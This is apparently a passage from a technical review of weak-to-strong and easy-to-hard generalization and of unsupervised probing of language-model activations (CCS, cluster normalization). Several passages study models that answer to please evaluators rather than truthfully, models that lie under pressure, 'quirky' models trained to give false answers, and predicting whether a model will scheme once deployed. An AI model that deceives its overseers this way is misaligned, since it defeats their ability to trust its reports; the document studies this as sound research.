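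| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 11% | 33% |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Measured c, correct to mislabeled | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bound on error, labeled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error, labeled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on error, unlabeled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student's error, unlabeled reviews | 16% | 29% |

For the positive reviews, the formula above gives 0.29 + 0.33 × (1 − 0.75) ≈ 0.37 if the student is perfectly stable. The 5% for negative reviews comes from a tighter version of the theorem. The bound correctly distinguished the class where the student fixed most of the labels' errors from the class where it did slightly worse than its labels. But this test used one dataset and one crude rule, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are limited.

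The older theorem would have been less useful here. It limits mistakes to a third of the data, so if unlabeled reviews count as mistakes, the rule must label at least two thirds. Even on the labeled positive reviews, Lang and colleagues' restated version of the theorem requires an expansion from mislabeled to correctly labeled reviews of at least 0.49, but they measured 0.32. The older training objective also contains the expansion, c, so someone has to know it before training.

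The use of GPT-4 points to a difficulty with human supervisors. A paraphrase can change the rule's label because the rule depends on two words. But if a radiologist has a wrong idea of what early pneumonia looks like, slightly altered copies of a film will probably get the same wrong label, so correctly labeled neighbors may be rare.

### Spurious features

The classifier that learned to treat a pacemaker as a sign of pneumonia relied on a spurious feature, which accompanied the right answer in the labeled films but is unrelated to the diagnosis in the rest of the archive. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) studied whether entropy minimization on unlabeled data removes this kind of error or makes it worse.

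In their model, a linear classifier adds a signal part and a spurious part to get a score s, and the sign of s is its answer. They approximate the entropy penalty by exp(−|s|), which is largest at s = 0 and falls as the classifier becomes more confident. In the unlabeled data, the spurious part is random noise centered at zero.

Suppose the spurious part of a film's score is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the signal part is 2, the score is 3 or 1, and the average penalty is (0.05 + 0.37)/2 = 0.21. Without the spurious part the penalty would be 0.14, so training reduces the weight on the pacemaker. If the signal part is 0, the penalty is 0.37 with the spurious part and 1 without it, so training increases the weight. The switch from increasing the weight to reducing it happens at a signal part of about 0.75.

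The weight on the pacemaker can grow even when average confidence is high and the classifier already does well on almost every film. When a film's signal part is 10, removing the spurious part lowers the penalty by only about 0.00002, so a single film with no signal outweighs about 25,000 such films. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that scores spread smoothly between the confident and the unconfident. They prove that training drives the spurious weight toward zero if the classes are also well separated and the starting classifier is fairly accurate and relies mainly on the signal.

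In their experiments with neural networks, self-training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. One network learned to predict gender from photographs in which hair color matched gender perfectly. Self-training raised its accuracy on photographs without that link from 81% to 88%. On handwritten digits whose color matched the digit 95% of the time in the labeled data, self-training raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When the match was only slightly higher, at 97%, accuracy started at 72% and self-training lowered it to 67%.

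The result also requires that the spurious feature be unrelated to the truth in the unlabeled data. This condition is hard to satisfy when the feature is the supervisor's opinion, which is correlated with the truth wherever the supervisor does better than chance. The correlation might vanish on questions far beyond the supervisor's ability, but for the result to apply there, the student would already have to be fairly accurate on those questions.

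### Theories without expansion

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) measures the gain by how much the student and supervisor disagree. It covers predictions of a number with squared error, and a student that chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that any average of two functions in the set is also in it. Training picks the function in this set closest to the supervisor's. If the true function is in the set too, a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives

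student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit,

where the misfit is the mean squared difference between student and supervisor. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. Extending the result to classification with cross-entropy took a further paper. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, also relaxed the convexity requirement by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, at the cost of an error term that vanishes as k grows.

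This account is attractive because a supervisor can measure the misfit without ground truth. But like Yao and colleagues' bound, it assumes the student can represent the truth. In Li and Cai's example, the student can represent neither of the two possible truths, and the misfit is 1 in both cases even though one results in a loss and the other in a gain.

In benign overfitting, the effect that Wu and Sahai studied, a student fits the weak labels almost perfectly and still improves on them. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives an example that can be worked by hand. The weak supervisor sees the target y, which has variance 1, mixed with an unrelated noise variable ζ. If the signal makes up 60% of the mixture's variance, the supervisor's best prediction is about 0.6y + 0.49ζ, with a mean squared error of 0.4² + 0.49² ≈ 0.40. The strong student sees y cleanly, along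 with many irrelevant features, which it uses to memorize the ζ part of the labels. These features have almost no effect on new inputs, so the student predicts about 0.6y on them, with an error of 0.16. As with the blood test, the student has no feature that follows the supervisor's mistakes.

Later theoretical work finds that such gains are fragile. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyzes a small convolutional network supervised by a linear one. With limited data, overfitting is benign or harmful depending on the conditions. With plentiful data, the gain appears early in training, and the paper observes that further training reduces performance, which matches the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues saw. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student that trains for fewer steps than its supervisor filters out part of the supervisor's noise, so it can beat the supervisor.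 *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) derives conditions for a gain in a simple regression model, and finds no gain in one regime because the student's bias is larger than the supervisor's.

The most pessimistic account treats the problem as transferring a concept. Somerstep and colleagues model a strong pretrained model as a mixture of several concepts, such as different personas, of which the supervisor wants one. The weak model demonstrates the right concept with errors. If the student fits the weak labels while training pulls it toward its original state with strength η, its expected error is at least

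(weak model's squared bias + η² × strong model's squared bias) / (1 + η)².

If both squared biases are 0.4, no choice of η brings the error below 0.2, however many labels there are. Somerstep and colleagues attribute the contrast with self-training theory partly to their setting, where outputs vary continuously rather than falling into separate classes. Without separate classes, there is no sparse region where a boundary could lie.

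Their refinement method uses the weak answers only to indicate the concept. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon 7B answered like a pirate and named John Wayne. With refinement, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman. The theory assumes that the strong model's mixture already contains the right answer. But *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* examines three strategies in the same kind of framework and finds that none meets its criteria for weak-to-strong generalization. The paper proposes a replacement that has better theoretical properties but is impractical to implement.

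### Which premises a supervisor could check

A supervisor without ground truth can check some of these conditions, but the ones that connect the labels to the truth are the hardest.

| Premise | Can a supervisor check it without ground truth? |
|---|---|
| The student gives neighbors the same answer | Yes, by comparing its answers to altered inputs |
| The student disagrees with the labels by a known amount | Yes, by counting |
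| Neighbors have the same true answer | Partly: a person may see that a paraphrase keeps a question's meaning without knowing the answer |
| A spurious feature is unrelated to the truth in the unlabeled data | Only by controlling the feature, for example by assigning patients to scanners at random |
| The supervisor is right on most of each class and each cluster | No |
| Mistakes have enough correctly labeled neighbors | No, since someone must know which labels are mistakes |
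| The student can represent the truth | No |

A trusted sample would help check the supervisor's accuracy. If 100 randomly chosen films from one class have 20 wrong labels, the true error rate for the class is between about 13% and 29% with 95% confidence, which is below the one-third limit. The early cases could still be mostly wrong, so each cluster needs its own sample. If 3 of 10 labels sampled from a cluster are wrong, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%, and the supervisor can't rule out that most of the cluster's labels are wrong. Hard clusters need these samples most, but they are also where people have the fewest trusted answers.

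## Trusted labels on easy questions only

People have the fewest trusted answers for hard questions, but they can label easy ones correctly. Easy-to-hard generalization trains on these easy labels. They are correct, unlike the labels in weak-to-strong training, but they don't come from a random sample of questions.

### A sample of clear cases

Suppose the radiologist labels only the 100 clearest films in the archive and gets all of them right. The rule linking a film to its diagnosis, P(Y|X), is the same for clear and unclear films, but the labeled films have a different distribution, P(X), from the archive as a whole. Statisticians call this covariate shift. Burns and colleagues contrast it with their main weak-to-strong setup, which involves more concept shift (the labels follow a different rule from the one the supervisor wants) and more label noise.

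The standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the labeled examples. If early pneumonia makes up 10% of the archive but only 2% of the labeled films, each labeled early case gets a weight of 5 and every other labeled film gets a weight of about 0.92. This correction fails if the labeled sample contains no early cases, which may happen when only the clearest films are labeled.

Suppose each chest X-ray has a single score from 0 to 10 for how dense its shadows are. The clearly healthy X-rays score 0 to 2 and the clear pneumonia cases score 8 to 10, so every cutoff between 2 and 8 fits the labels perfectly. If early pneumonia cases score between 3 and 5, a cutoff of 2.5 finds all of them and a cutoff of 6 misses all of them. The labels are enough to identify the concept, since they show which end of the scale means pneumonia, but they provide almost no information about where the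 boundary lies.

Labels on easy films don't show where the boundary is, so the learner has to find it some other way. Unlabeled films help if few of them lie near the boundary. The main argument for easy-to-hard generalization is that if a pretrained model already represents the boundary, easy examples can show which concept is meant as well as hard ones can.

### Chess puzzles and language tasks

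Burns and colleagues tested this with puzzles from the chess site Lichess, which gives puzzles and players Elo ratings by treating each attempt as a game between them. They trained models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. Each training set had 50,000 puzzles, except that only 25,000 were available below 800.

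Averaged over all test puzzles, the models trained on easy puzzles did better than the same models with no puzzle training. On the hard puzzles, they did about as well or slightly worse. The gains usually extended to puzzles rated above the training range, often to ratings of 1500 or more, but on the hardest puzzles the trained models did worse than the untrained ones.

One plausible explanation is that the models already knew what kind of answer to give before they saw any labels, and easy puzzles don't teach them to find difficult moves. The prompts used the same notation as the chess games in the pretraining data, and those games came only from players rated 1800 or higher. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation. They caution that the ratings measure difficulty for people, and that a rating covers a puzzle's whole sequence of moves, while the models had to predict only the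 first.

Language tasks have no such ratings, so Burns and colleagues defined an example's difficulty as the smallest amount of pretraining compute at which a model and all larger models got it right. If the smallest of four models is right, the next one wrong and the two largest right, the example's difficulty is the third model's pretraining compute. They then trained models on correctly labeled examples up to a given difficulty, keeping the number of examples fixed, and tested them on examples of every difficulty.

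Accuracy generally rose as the training set included harder examples, so training only on easy examples gave worse results even though all their labels were correct. Large models still often did well with easy examples alone. Small models' accuracy eventually fell when the training examples became too hard for them to fit.

In a preliminary version of this setup, difficulty ratings came from GPT-4's choices of the easier question in each pair. Students trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions improved faster with model size than students in the main weak-to-strong experiments. But the ratings may have been noisy, which would have put some hard questions in the easy set. GPT-4 also tended to rate longer questions as harder, although the extra context can make them easier for a small model.

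### School questions for college exams

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported much better results with open models. They used several measures of difficulty based on human judgment, including these:

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 |
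| MMLU (science and mathematics subjects) | High school | College |
| StrategyQA (yes/no trivia) | 1–2 reasoning steps | 4–5 reasoning steps |
| GSM8k (mathematics word problems) | 2–3 reasoning steps | 6–11 reasoning steps |

Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), compares three versions of one model on the hard questions:

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

Here "easy" and "hard" are the scores after training on easy or hard labeled questions, and "unsupervised" is the score with no labeled examples. If a model scores 50% without labels, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, its SGR is 80%. Unlike PGR, SGR doesn't count what the strong model could already do. The chess models would have an SGR of about zero on hard puzzles, assuming training on hard puzzles helps.

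For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure of difficulty. Most experiments supplied the labels as eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning and linear probes on 160 examples gave broadly similar results. On the college questions, SGR was near 100% for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

A wider gap in difficulty reduced the benefit. On college questions, SGR fell from 74% with eighth-grade science examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues also checked whether the examples only taught the answer format. Trivial questions in the same format gave different results from real ones, so the content of the examples mattered.

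Labels on easy questions can be better for training than labels on hard ones, because people make fewer mistakes on easy questions. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions have twice the labeling error of easy ones. Under that assumption, linear probes trained on easy questions were more accurate on college questions than probes trained on hard ones once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard labels. Such rates are plausible, since experts get roughly 10% of MMLU questions wrong and at least 28% of the questions on GPQA, a harder graduate-level test.

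Research on older models had often found that they generalized poorly from easy to hard problems. Hase and colleagues think that models like Llama 2 do better because they learn much more in pretraining. The researchers couldn't rule out that the test questions appeared in the pretraining data, in which case the models may have remembered some hard answers.

### Training a checker on easy problems

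Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that learns to check easy solutions may be able to check harder ones too. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. They trained a solver and an evaluator, which scores each step of a solution, on levels 1 to 3. They then trained the solver by reinforcement learning on problems of all levels. On levels 4 and 5, its only reward came from the evaluator, so these problems served as the unlabeled data.

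The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems that 7-billion-parameter solvers got right. PRM800K and MetaMath are sets of worked solutions that language models wrote.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, levels 1–3 | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, levels 1–3 | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
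| MetaMath, levels 1–5 | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |

The 34.0% beat the previous best reinforcement learning result, 33.0%, which used training data from all five levels. But almost all of the improvement was on easy problems. The scores imply that about 262 of the test problems were hard, so reinforcement learning added roughly seven correct hard answers with PRM800K and three with MetaMath. These gains could be chance. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training based on accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, so they used correct answers to hard problems, and a real supervisor wouldn't have those answers.

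The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished solutions. The solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and a vote weighted by the evaluator's scores decided the answer. This weighting improved on a plain majority vote more on hard problems than on easy ones. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% accuracy overall.

The approach also worked on programming problems. An evaluator trained only on introductory problems chose the program it rated best out of 16. Compared with taking the solver's single most likely program, this raised the share of interview-level problems fully solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems from 1% to 3%.

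### Truth and human opinion get the same label

All of this assumes that the easy labels name the concept the supervisor wants. But clear films are the ones on which the radiologist is right, so "this film shows pneumonia" and "the radiologist would say this film shows pneumonia" receive the same labels. Call the two concepts T and H. A learner that weighs them against each other computes

odds of T to H after training = odds before training × P(labels | T) / P(labels | H).

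The ratio of probabilities is 1 on clear films, so even a million of them would leave the odds unchanged. The two concepts give different labels only on films that the radiologist would get wrong, and the training set contains none of those.

Easy labels still have an advantage over weak labels on hard cases, because those weak labels favor H. Suppose both concepts allow for random slips on 1% of labels. A mistake that the radiologist's habits predict has a probability of 0.99 under H and 0.01 under T, so it multiplies the odds in favor of H by 99. Ten such mistakes multiply them by about 10²⁰. Leaving out hard cases removes this evidence only if the easy set has almost no mislabeled cases.

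Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes, including about things people can't check. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* uses a coin flip as an analogy for whether the model reports the truth or what the questioner thinks is true. But the odds before training need not be even, because they depend on how salient each concept is in the pretrained model, and either may be easier to learn.

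*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the objection. In its example, an AI reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers see the same reports, so they can reward correct answers about those measurements but can't check whether the sun was shining. An honest model would give its best guess about the sunshine. Another model might give whatever answer the evaluators would accept, and both would earn full reward in training.

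One theorem shows that no training strategy that uses only feedback on the model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. It does not establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest model, or rule out methods that use the model's internal activations or otherwise favor one of two models that behave equally well.

An online post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, proposed studying the question with translation, for instance by having people who can't read French train a model to answer questions about French text. One commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Complete honesty fits the training data, but so do coherent answers that are often wrong and every level of accuracy in between.

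The reply was that people can keep adding checks for consistency and plausibility, each of which rules out some wrong ways of answering. Eventually the truth may be the easiest thing to learn that passes every check. Translation is also a more promising case than decision-making, because an honest translator applies the same rule to easy and hard text.

### Which concept do models learn?

High scores on hard benchmark questions are weak evidence that a model has learned the truth, because the answers to those questions also come from people. A model that had learned "what a well-informed person would say" could do just as well on Hase and colleagues' college questions. They suggest that easy examples lead models to rely on an internal representation of truthfulness that doesn't depend on difficulty, but their tests can't separate the two explanations. Separating them requires questions where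 the true answer differs from what a well-informed person would say.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

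They then trained linear probes on the models' activations, using only the easiest quarter of the questions and only prompts with Alice's name, where "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to output" receive the same label. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob's name, where the two usually differ. The best probe had an ROC AUC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct labels for Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the change in difficulty, it recovered 89%.

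So the probes mostly followed the truth. Those reading activations from the middle layers did so fairly reliably, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer on which a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer, measured only on data like the training set. A supervisor could apply this rule without any labels for hard questions.

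Recovery also rose with the base model's capability but varied between datasets. The same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 40% on science questions.

The experiment favored the probes in some ways. Fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may have made the truth more salient, and Bob's rules were simple. The rival concept was also the model's own output, not human opinion. A superhuman model might represent both the truth and what people believe, and a probe trained on easy questions could pick up either.

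There is some evidence that models can become more truthful on a task without any labels for it. In 2025, Anthropic studied situations in which models made false statements under pressure to lie but answered truthfully when that pressure was removed, so they apparently already had the correct information. Honesty techniques that used no supervision on those tasks made the models' answers more truthful. Learning new facts can't explain this improvement, but measuring it still required knowing which answers were true.

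Canavan and colleagues found that easy-to-hard methods became unreliable when the data had unbalanced classes or a feature more salient than truth.

A supervisor could try to choose an easy training task on which success reliably predicts success on the hard one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of training models to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that they can then predict whether a model will scheme once people are using it. If the transfer were predictable, nobody would need to grade the hard task, but finding out whether it is predictable requires a way to grade that task, which the supervisor lacks.

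## Finding truth in a model's activations without labels

Correct labels on easy questions fit both the truth and human opinion. A method that uses no labels avoids any bias toward human opinion that the labels might introduce. The best-known attempt is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS searches a language model's activations, rather than its answers, for a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

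The search relies on the logical rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to follow this pattern, so searching for it should find truth.

### Contrast pairs and the loss

CCS turns each question into a contrast pair of texts, x⁺ and x⁻, such as "Is Lyon in France? Yes" and "Is Lyon in France? No". Exactly one of the two is true. CCS runs the language model on both and records its activations at the last token of each.

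The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is that one comes from texts ending in "Yes" and the other from texts ending in "No". CCS removes this difference by subtracting each set's average from every activation in that set. It also rescales the activations, which matters less. A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true. The language model's weights don't change.

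If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's two probabilities, the loss for one pair is

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second is the confidence term, which is zero when the probe is certain that at least one of the texts is false. The table gives the loss for four probes.

| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
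|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.0064 | 0.0073 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Calls both false | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0025 | 0.8125 |
| Calls both true | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9025 | 1.7125 |

The undecided probe is perfectly consistent, so the consistency term alone can't rule it out. The confidence term alone wouldn't rule out a probe that labels everything false. CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a 93.5% probability of "Yes" for the good probe.

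Both terms of the CCS loss come from semi-supervised learning. The first is consistency training with a negated copy in place of a rephrased one, so the answer should flip. When the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one, the confidence term becomes min(p, 1 − p)², where p is the statement's probability. This is zero at certainty and highest at p = 0.5, so it acts as an entropy penalty. In the hospital example, semi-supervised learning would add these terms to a loss on the radiologist's 100 labeled films, whereas CCS uses only the terms for unlabeled data.

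The method still needs a rough class balance. Suppose the activations of true texts lie at +1 along some direction and those of false texts at −1. If the correct answer is "Yes" for half of the questions, subtracting the averages changes nothing. If it is "Yes" for 90%, the average "Yes" text lies at 0.8, so the true ones move to 0.2 and the false ones to −1.8. Most pairs then lie close to 0, and the variance along the truth direction falls to 36% of its balanced value. Burns and colleagues balanced all their datasets. Angsten and Hays (2023) showed in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that the method depends on this balance.

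### Results against zero-shot prompting

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including sentiment, topic classification and commonsense reasoning, with about nine prompt wordings per dataset. The main baseline was zero-shot prompting, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. A calibrated version shifts the threshold so that half of the predictions fall on each side. The averages in the table leave out one model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

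| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8 | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| Top principal component | 70.1 | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression on correct labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

CCS beat calibrated prompting by four points, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The gain was almost 13 points on T5, but CCS did two points worse on RoBERTa. The supervised probe shows that the activations held much more information than CCS extracted.

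Another test put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question. Most models were unaffected, but the calibrated accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations seem to hold an answer that the output doesn't. However, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the model's output, so the wrong answers may have confused the model more than they encouraged false answers. CCS was also robust only when it used activations from the model's encoder, the part that reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

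The principal component method takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It has no consistency term, yet it came within about a point of CCS.

### Any yes/no feature can reach the lowest loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, disputed the claim that few features besides truth fit the loss. Their first theorem covers any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question q. Define a probe by

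p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

This probe achieves the optimal CCS loss, and its averaged prediction for each question is h(q).

The proof is by substitution. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0. The confidence term is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The loss can't be negative, so 0 is optimal. The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h.

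The proof doesn't depend on the content of the questions. The function h could be 1 for questions with an odd number of letters, or for X-rays from one make of scanner. For twenty questions there are 2²⁰ such functions, about a million, and the loss is zero for all of them.

Real probes use a sigmoid, so they never output exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem therefore covers any probe. A probe p can be made to give the answers of an arbitrary classifier g by replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on the questions where p and g disagree. The sum of the two probabilities then differs from one by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the squared error doesn't change.

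The original loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not near 1, so Farquhar and colleagues corrected it so that the confidence term also stays the same when a probe is reversed. Their symmetric version squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The good probe in the table then has a loss of 0.0009 + 0.05² = 0.0034, and so does its reversal, with p⁺ = 0.05 and p⁻ = 0.92. Under the original loss, the reversed probe scores better than the good one, 0.0034 against 0.0073.

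The theorems don't show that training will find an arbitrary probe, or that such a probe can be linear. But requiring a linear probe rules out little when data are scarce. If the activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear probe can generally fit any labeling that splits the training questions evenly, and larger weights bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. In that case, the loss can't explain why training would select truth over the other labelings.

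### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues then checked which features the methods find in practice. They wrote prompts asking whether a movie review was positive or negative, and randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. They trained 50 probes on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes differed only in their random starting points.

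The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but adding the words reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. The principal component method and k-means, which sorts points into clusters, mostly separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. CCS probes were split, with a substantial number identifying the extra word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified the reviews well, so the information was still in the activations.

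The next experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her a randomly chosen verdict on the review. The probes predicted Alice's verdict accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla, while T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, needed five. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may be detecting whether Alice's verdict matches the answer at the end of the prompt, rather than her opinion itself.

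In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. She never stated an opinion on the question being asked. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the others gave the right one. All the CCS probes had the same data and loss, and differed only in their random starting weights. The other unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

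### Why the most salient split wins

A probe on contrast pairs can, surprisingly, pick up the extra word even though it is the same in both texts of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attribute this to how models combine features. A model may represent "ends in positive" slightly differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" does.

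Suppose that, along one direction, the two texts of a pair lie at +1.5 and −1.5 in "Banana" prompts and at +0.5 and −0.5 in "Shed" prompts. CCS subtracts the averages, +1 and −1, to remove the "Yes"/"No" difference. This leaves the "Banana" pairs at +0.5 and −0.5 and the "Shed" pairs at −0.5 and +0.5. The two texts of each pair are now on opposite sides of zero and equally far from it, as the consistency term requires, but which text is on which side depends only on the extra word.

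If the split along this direction is wider than the one along the truth direction, a probe can reach high confidence more easily on the extra word. Laurito and colleagues show that the variance of the pair differences combines the two goals of CCS. For scores X and Y, each averaging zero, it is

E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms grow as the scores move away from the middle, as the confidence condition requires. The last term increases the total when the scores have opposite signs, as the consistency condition requires. A probe that minimizes the CCS loss therefore tends to find a direction with high variance, much like the principal component method.

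Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately on five datasets where CCS works well, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Probes trained on the confidence term alone scored between 81% and 100%, and probes trained on the consistency term alone scored between 60% and 70%. Two other ways of ruling out the always-undecided probe did not fix the consistency-only probes, so the confidence term does more than prevent that failure. It also pulls the probe toward directions with high variance. The confidence term, which resembles entropy minimization, thus contributed more to performance than the logical property that motivated the method.

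CCS finds truth when truth is the most salient way to divide the pairs into two groups. Otherwise, the prompt, the model and the starting weights all influence what it finds.

### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues remove distracting features before training the probe. They average the two activations of each pair, which cancels whatever differs between the texts, including truth, and leaves what they share, such as the extra word. They then cluster the averages and normalize each cluster separately. In the example, the "Banana" cluster has averages of +1.5 and −1.5, and the "Shed" cluster has averages of +0.5 and −0.5. Subtracting these averages makes every score along this direction zero, so the direction is no longer useful to a probe.

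The table shows the accuracy in percent on movie sentiment with Mistral-7B.

| Method | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| CCS, ordinary normalization | 53 | 56 |
| CCS, cluster normalization | 77 | 77 |
| Top principal component, ordinary | 51 | 68 |
| Top principal component, cluster | 81 | 69 |
| Logistic regression on correct labels | 94 | 85 |

Laurito and colleagues also found that Alice's opinion affected the probes less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, most ordinary CCS probes did no better than chance on the reviews, but only a few had learned her opinion. The probes for other models often did track her opinion, though less strongly than in the original experiment. On three models, Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies at all.

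Cluster normalization can also remove information about the truth when the distracting feature is correlated with it. If one cluster holds films from a ward where nearly every patient has pneumonia, subtracting that cluster's averages removes most of the difference between true and false statements, as in the calculation for unbalanced classes. Both experiments avoided this problem because the researchers assigned the words and opinions at random.

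The method also can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is imitating. Farquhar and colleagues found that probes did better on questions about common misconceptions when the prompt included instructions to read each question literally and avoid myths, whether or not it also mentioned a fictional Professor Smith. In a similar test by Laurito and colleagues on true and false claims, probes scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor prompt. Cluster normalization barely changed these scores (65% and 76%), because nobody had added a distracting feature for it to remove.

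### Cleaner contrast pairs

Cluster normalization doesn't help with features that differ within each pair, because averaging the pair cancels them too. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. CCS averaged only 59% accuracy on it. The two candidate events often differ in how pleasant they are, as in "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him", so the two halves of a pair differ in sentiment as well as truth.

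They found this by solving for all the contrastive directions at once instead of training a single probe. For a direction n, they compare the variance of the pair sums x⁺ + x⁻ with that of the individual texts. The difference between the two is proportional to the average of

2(n·x⁺)(n·x⁻),

which is most negative when the two texts have large scores of opposite sign. Finding the directions that minimize it is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. The eigenvalues rank the directions by how strongly the pairs contrast along them. On datasets where CCS was reliable, the first one stood out clearly, and on the others several were of similar size.

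For COPA, the first direction tracked sentiment. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the 68% of the best of 30 CCS probes. A supervisor without labels could compute the eigenvalues and learn that the pairs contain more than one feature. Schouten and Bloem identified the sentiment direction by reading the examples with the most extreme scores, but they needed correct answers to confirm that the second direction tracked truth.

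Writing pairs that differ only in truth would be better still, but Schouten and Bloem think this is impossible to do perfectly. People also probably couldn't check the pairs for hidden differences when the questions are beyond human understanding.

### Labels don't remove the ambiguity either

Supervised probes also depend on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained on easy questions mostly followed the truth rather than the model's false output, although the labels were consistent with either.

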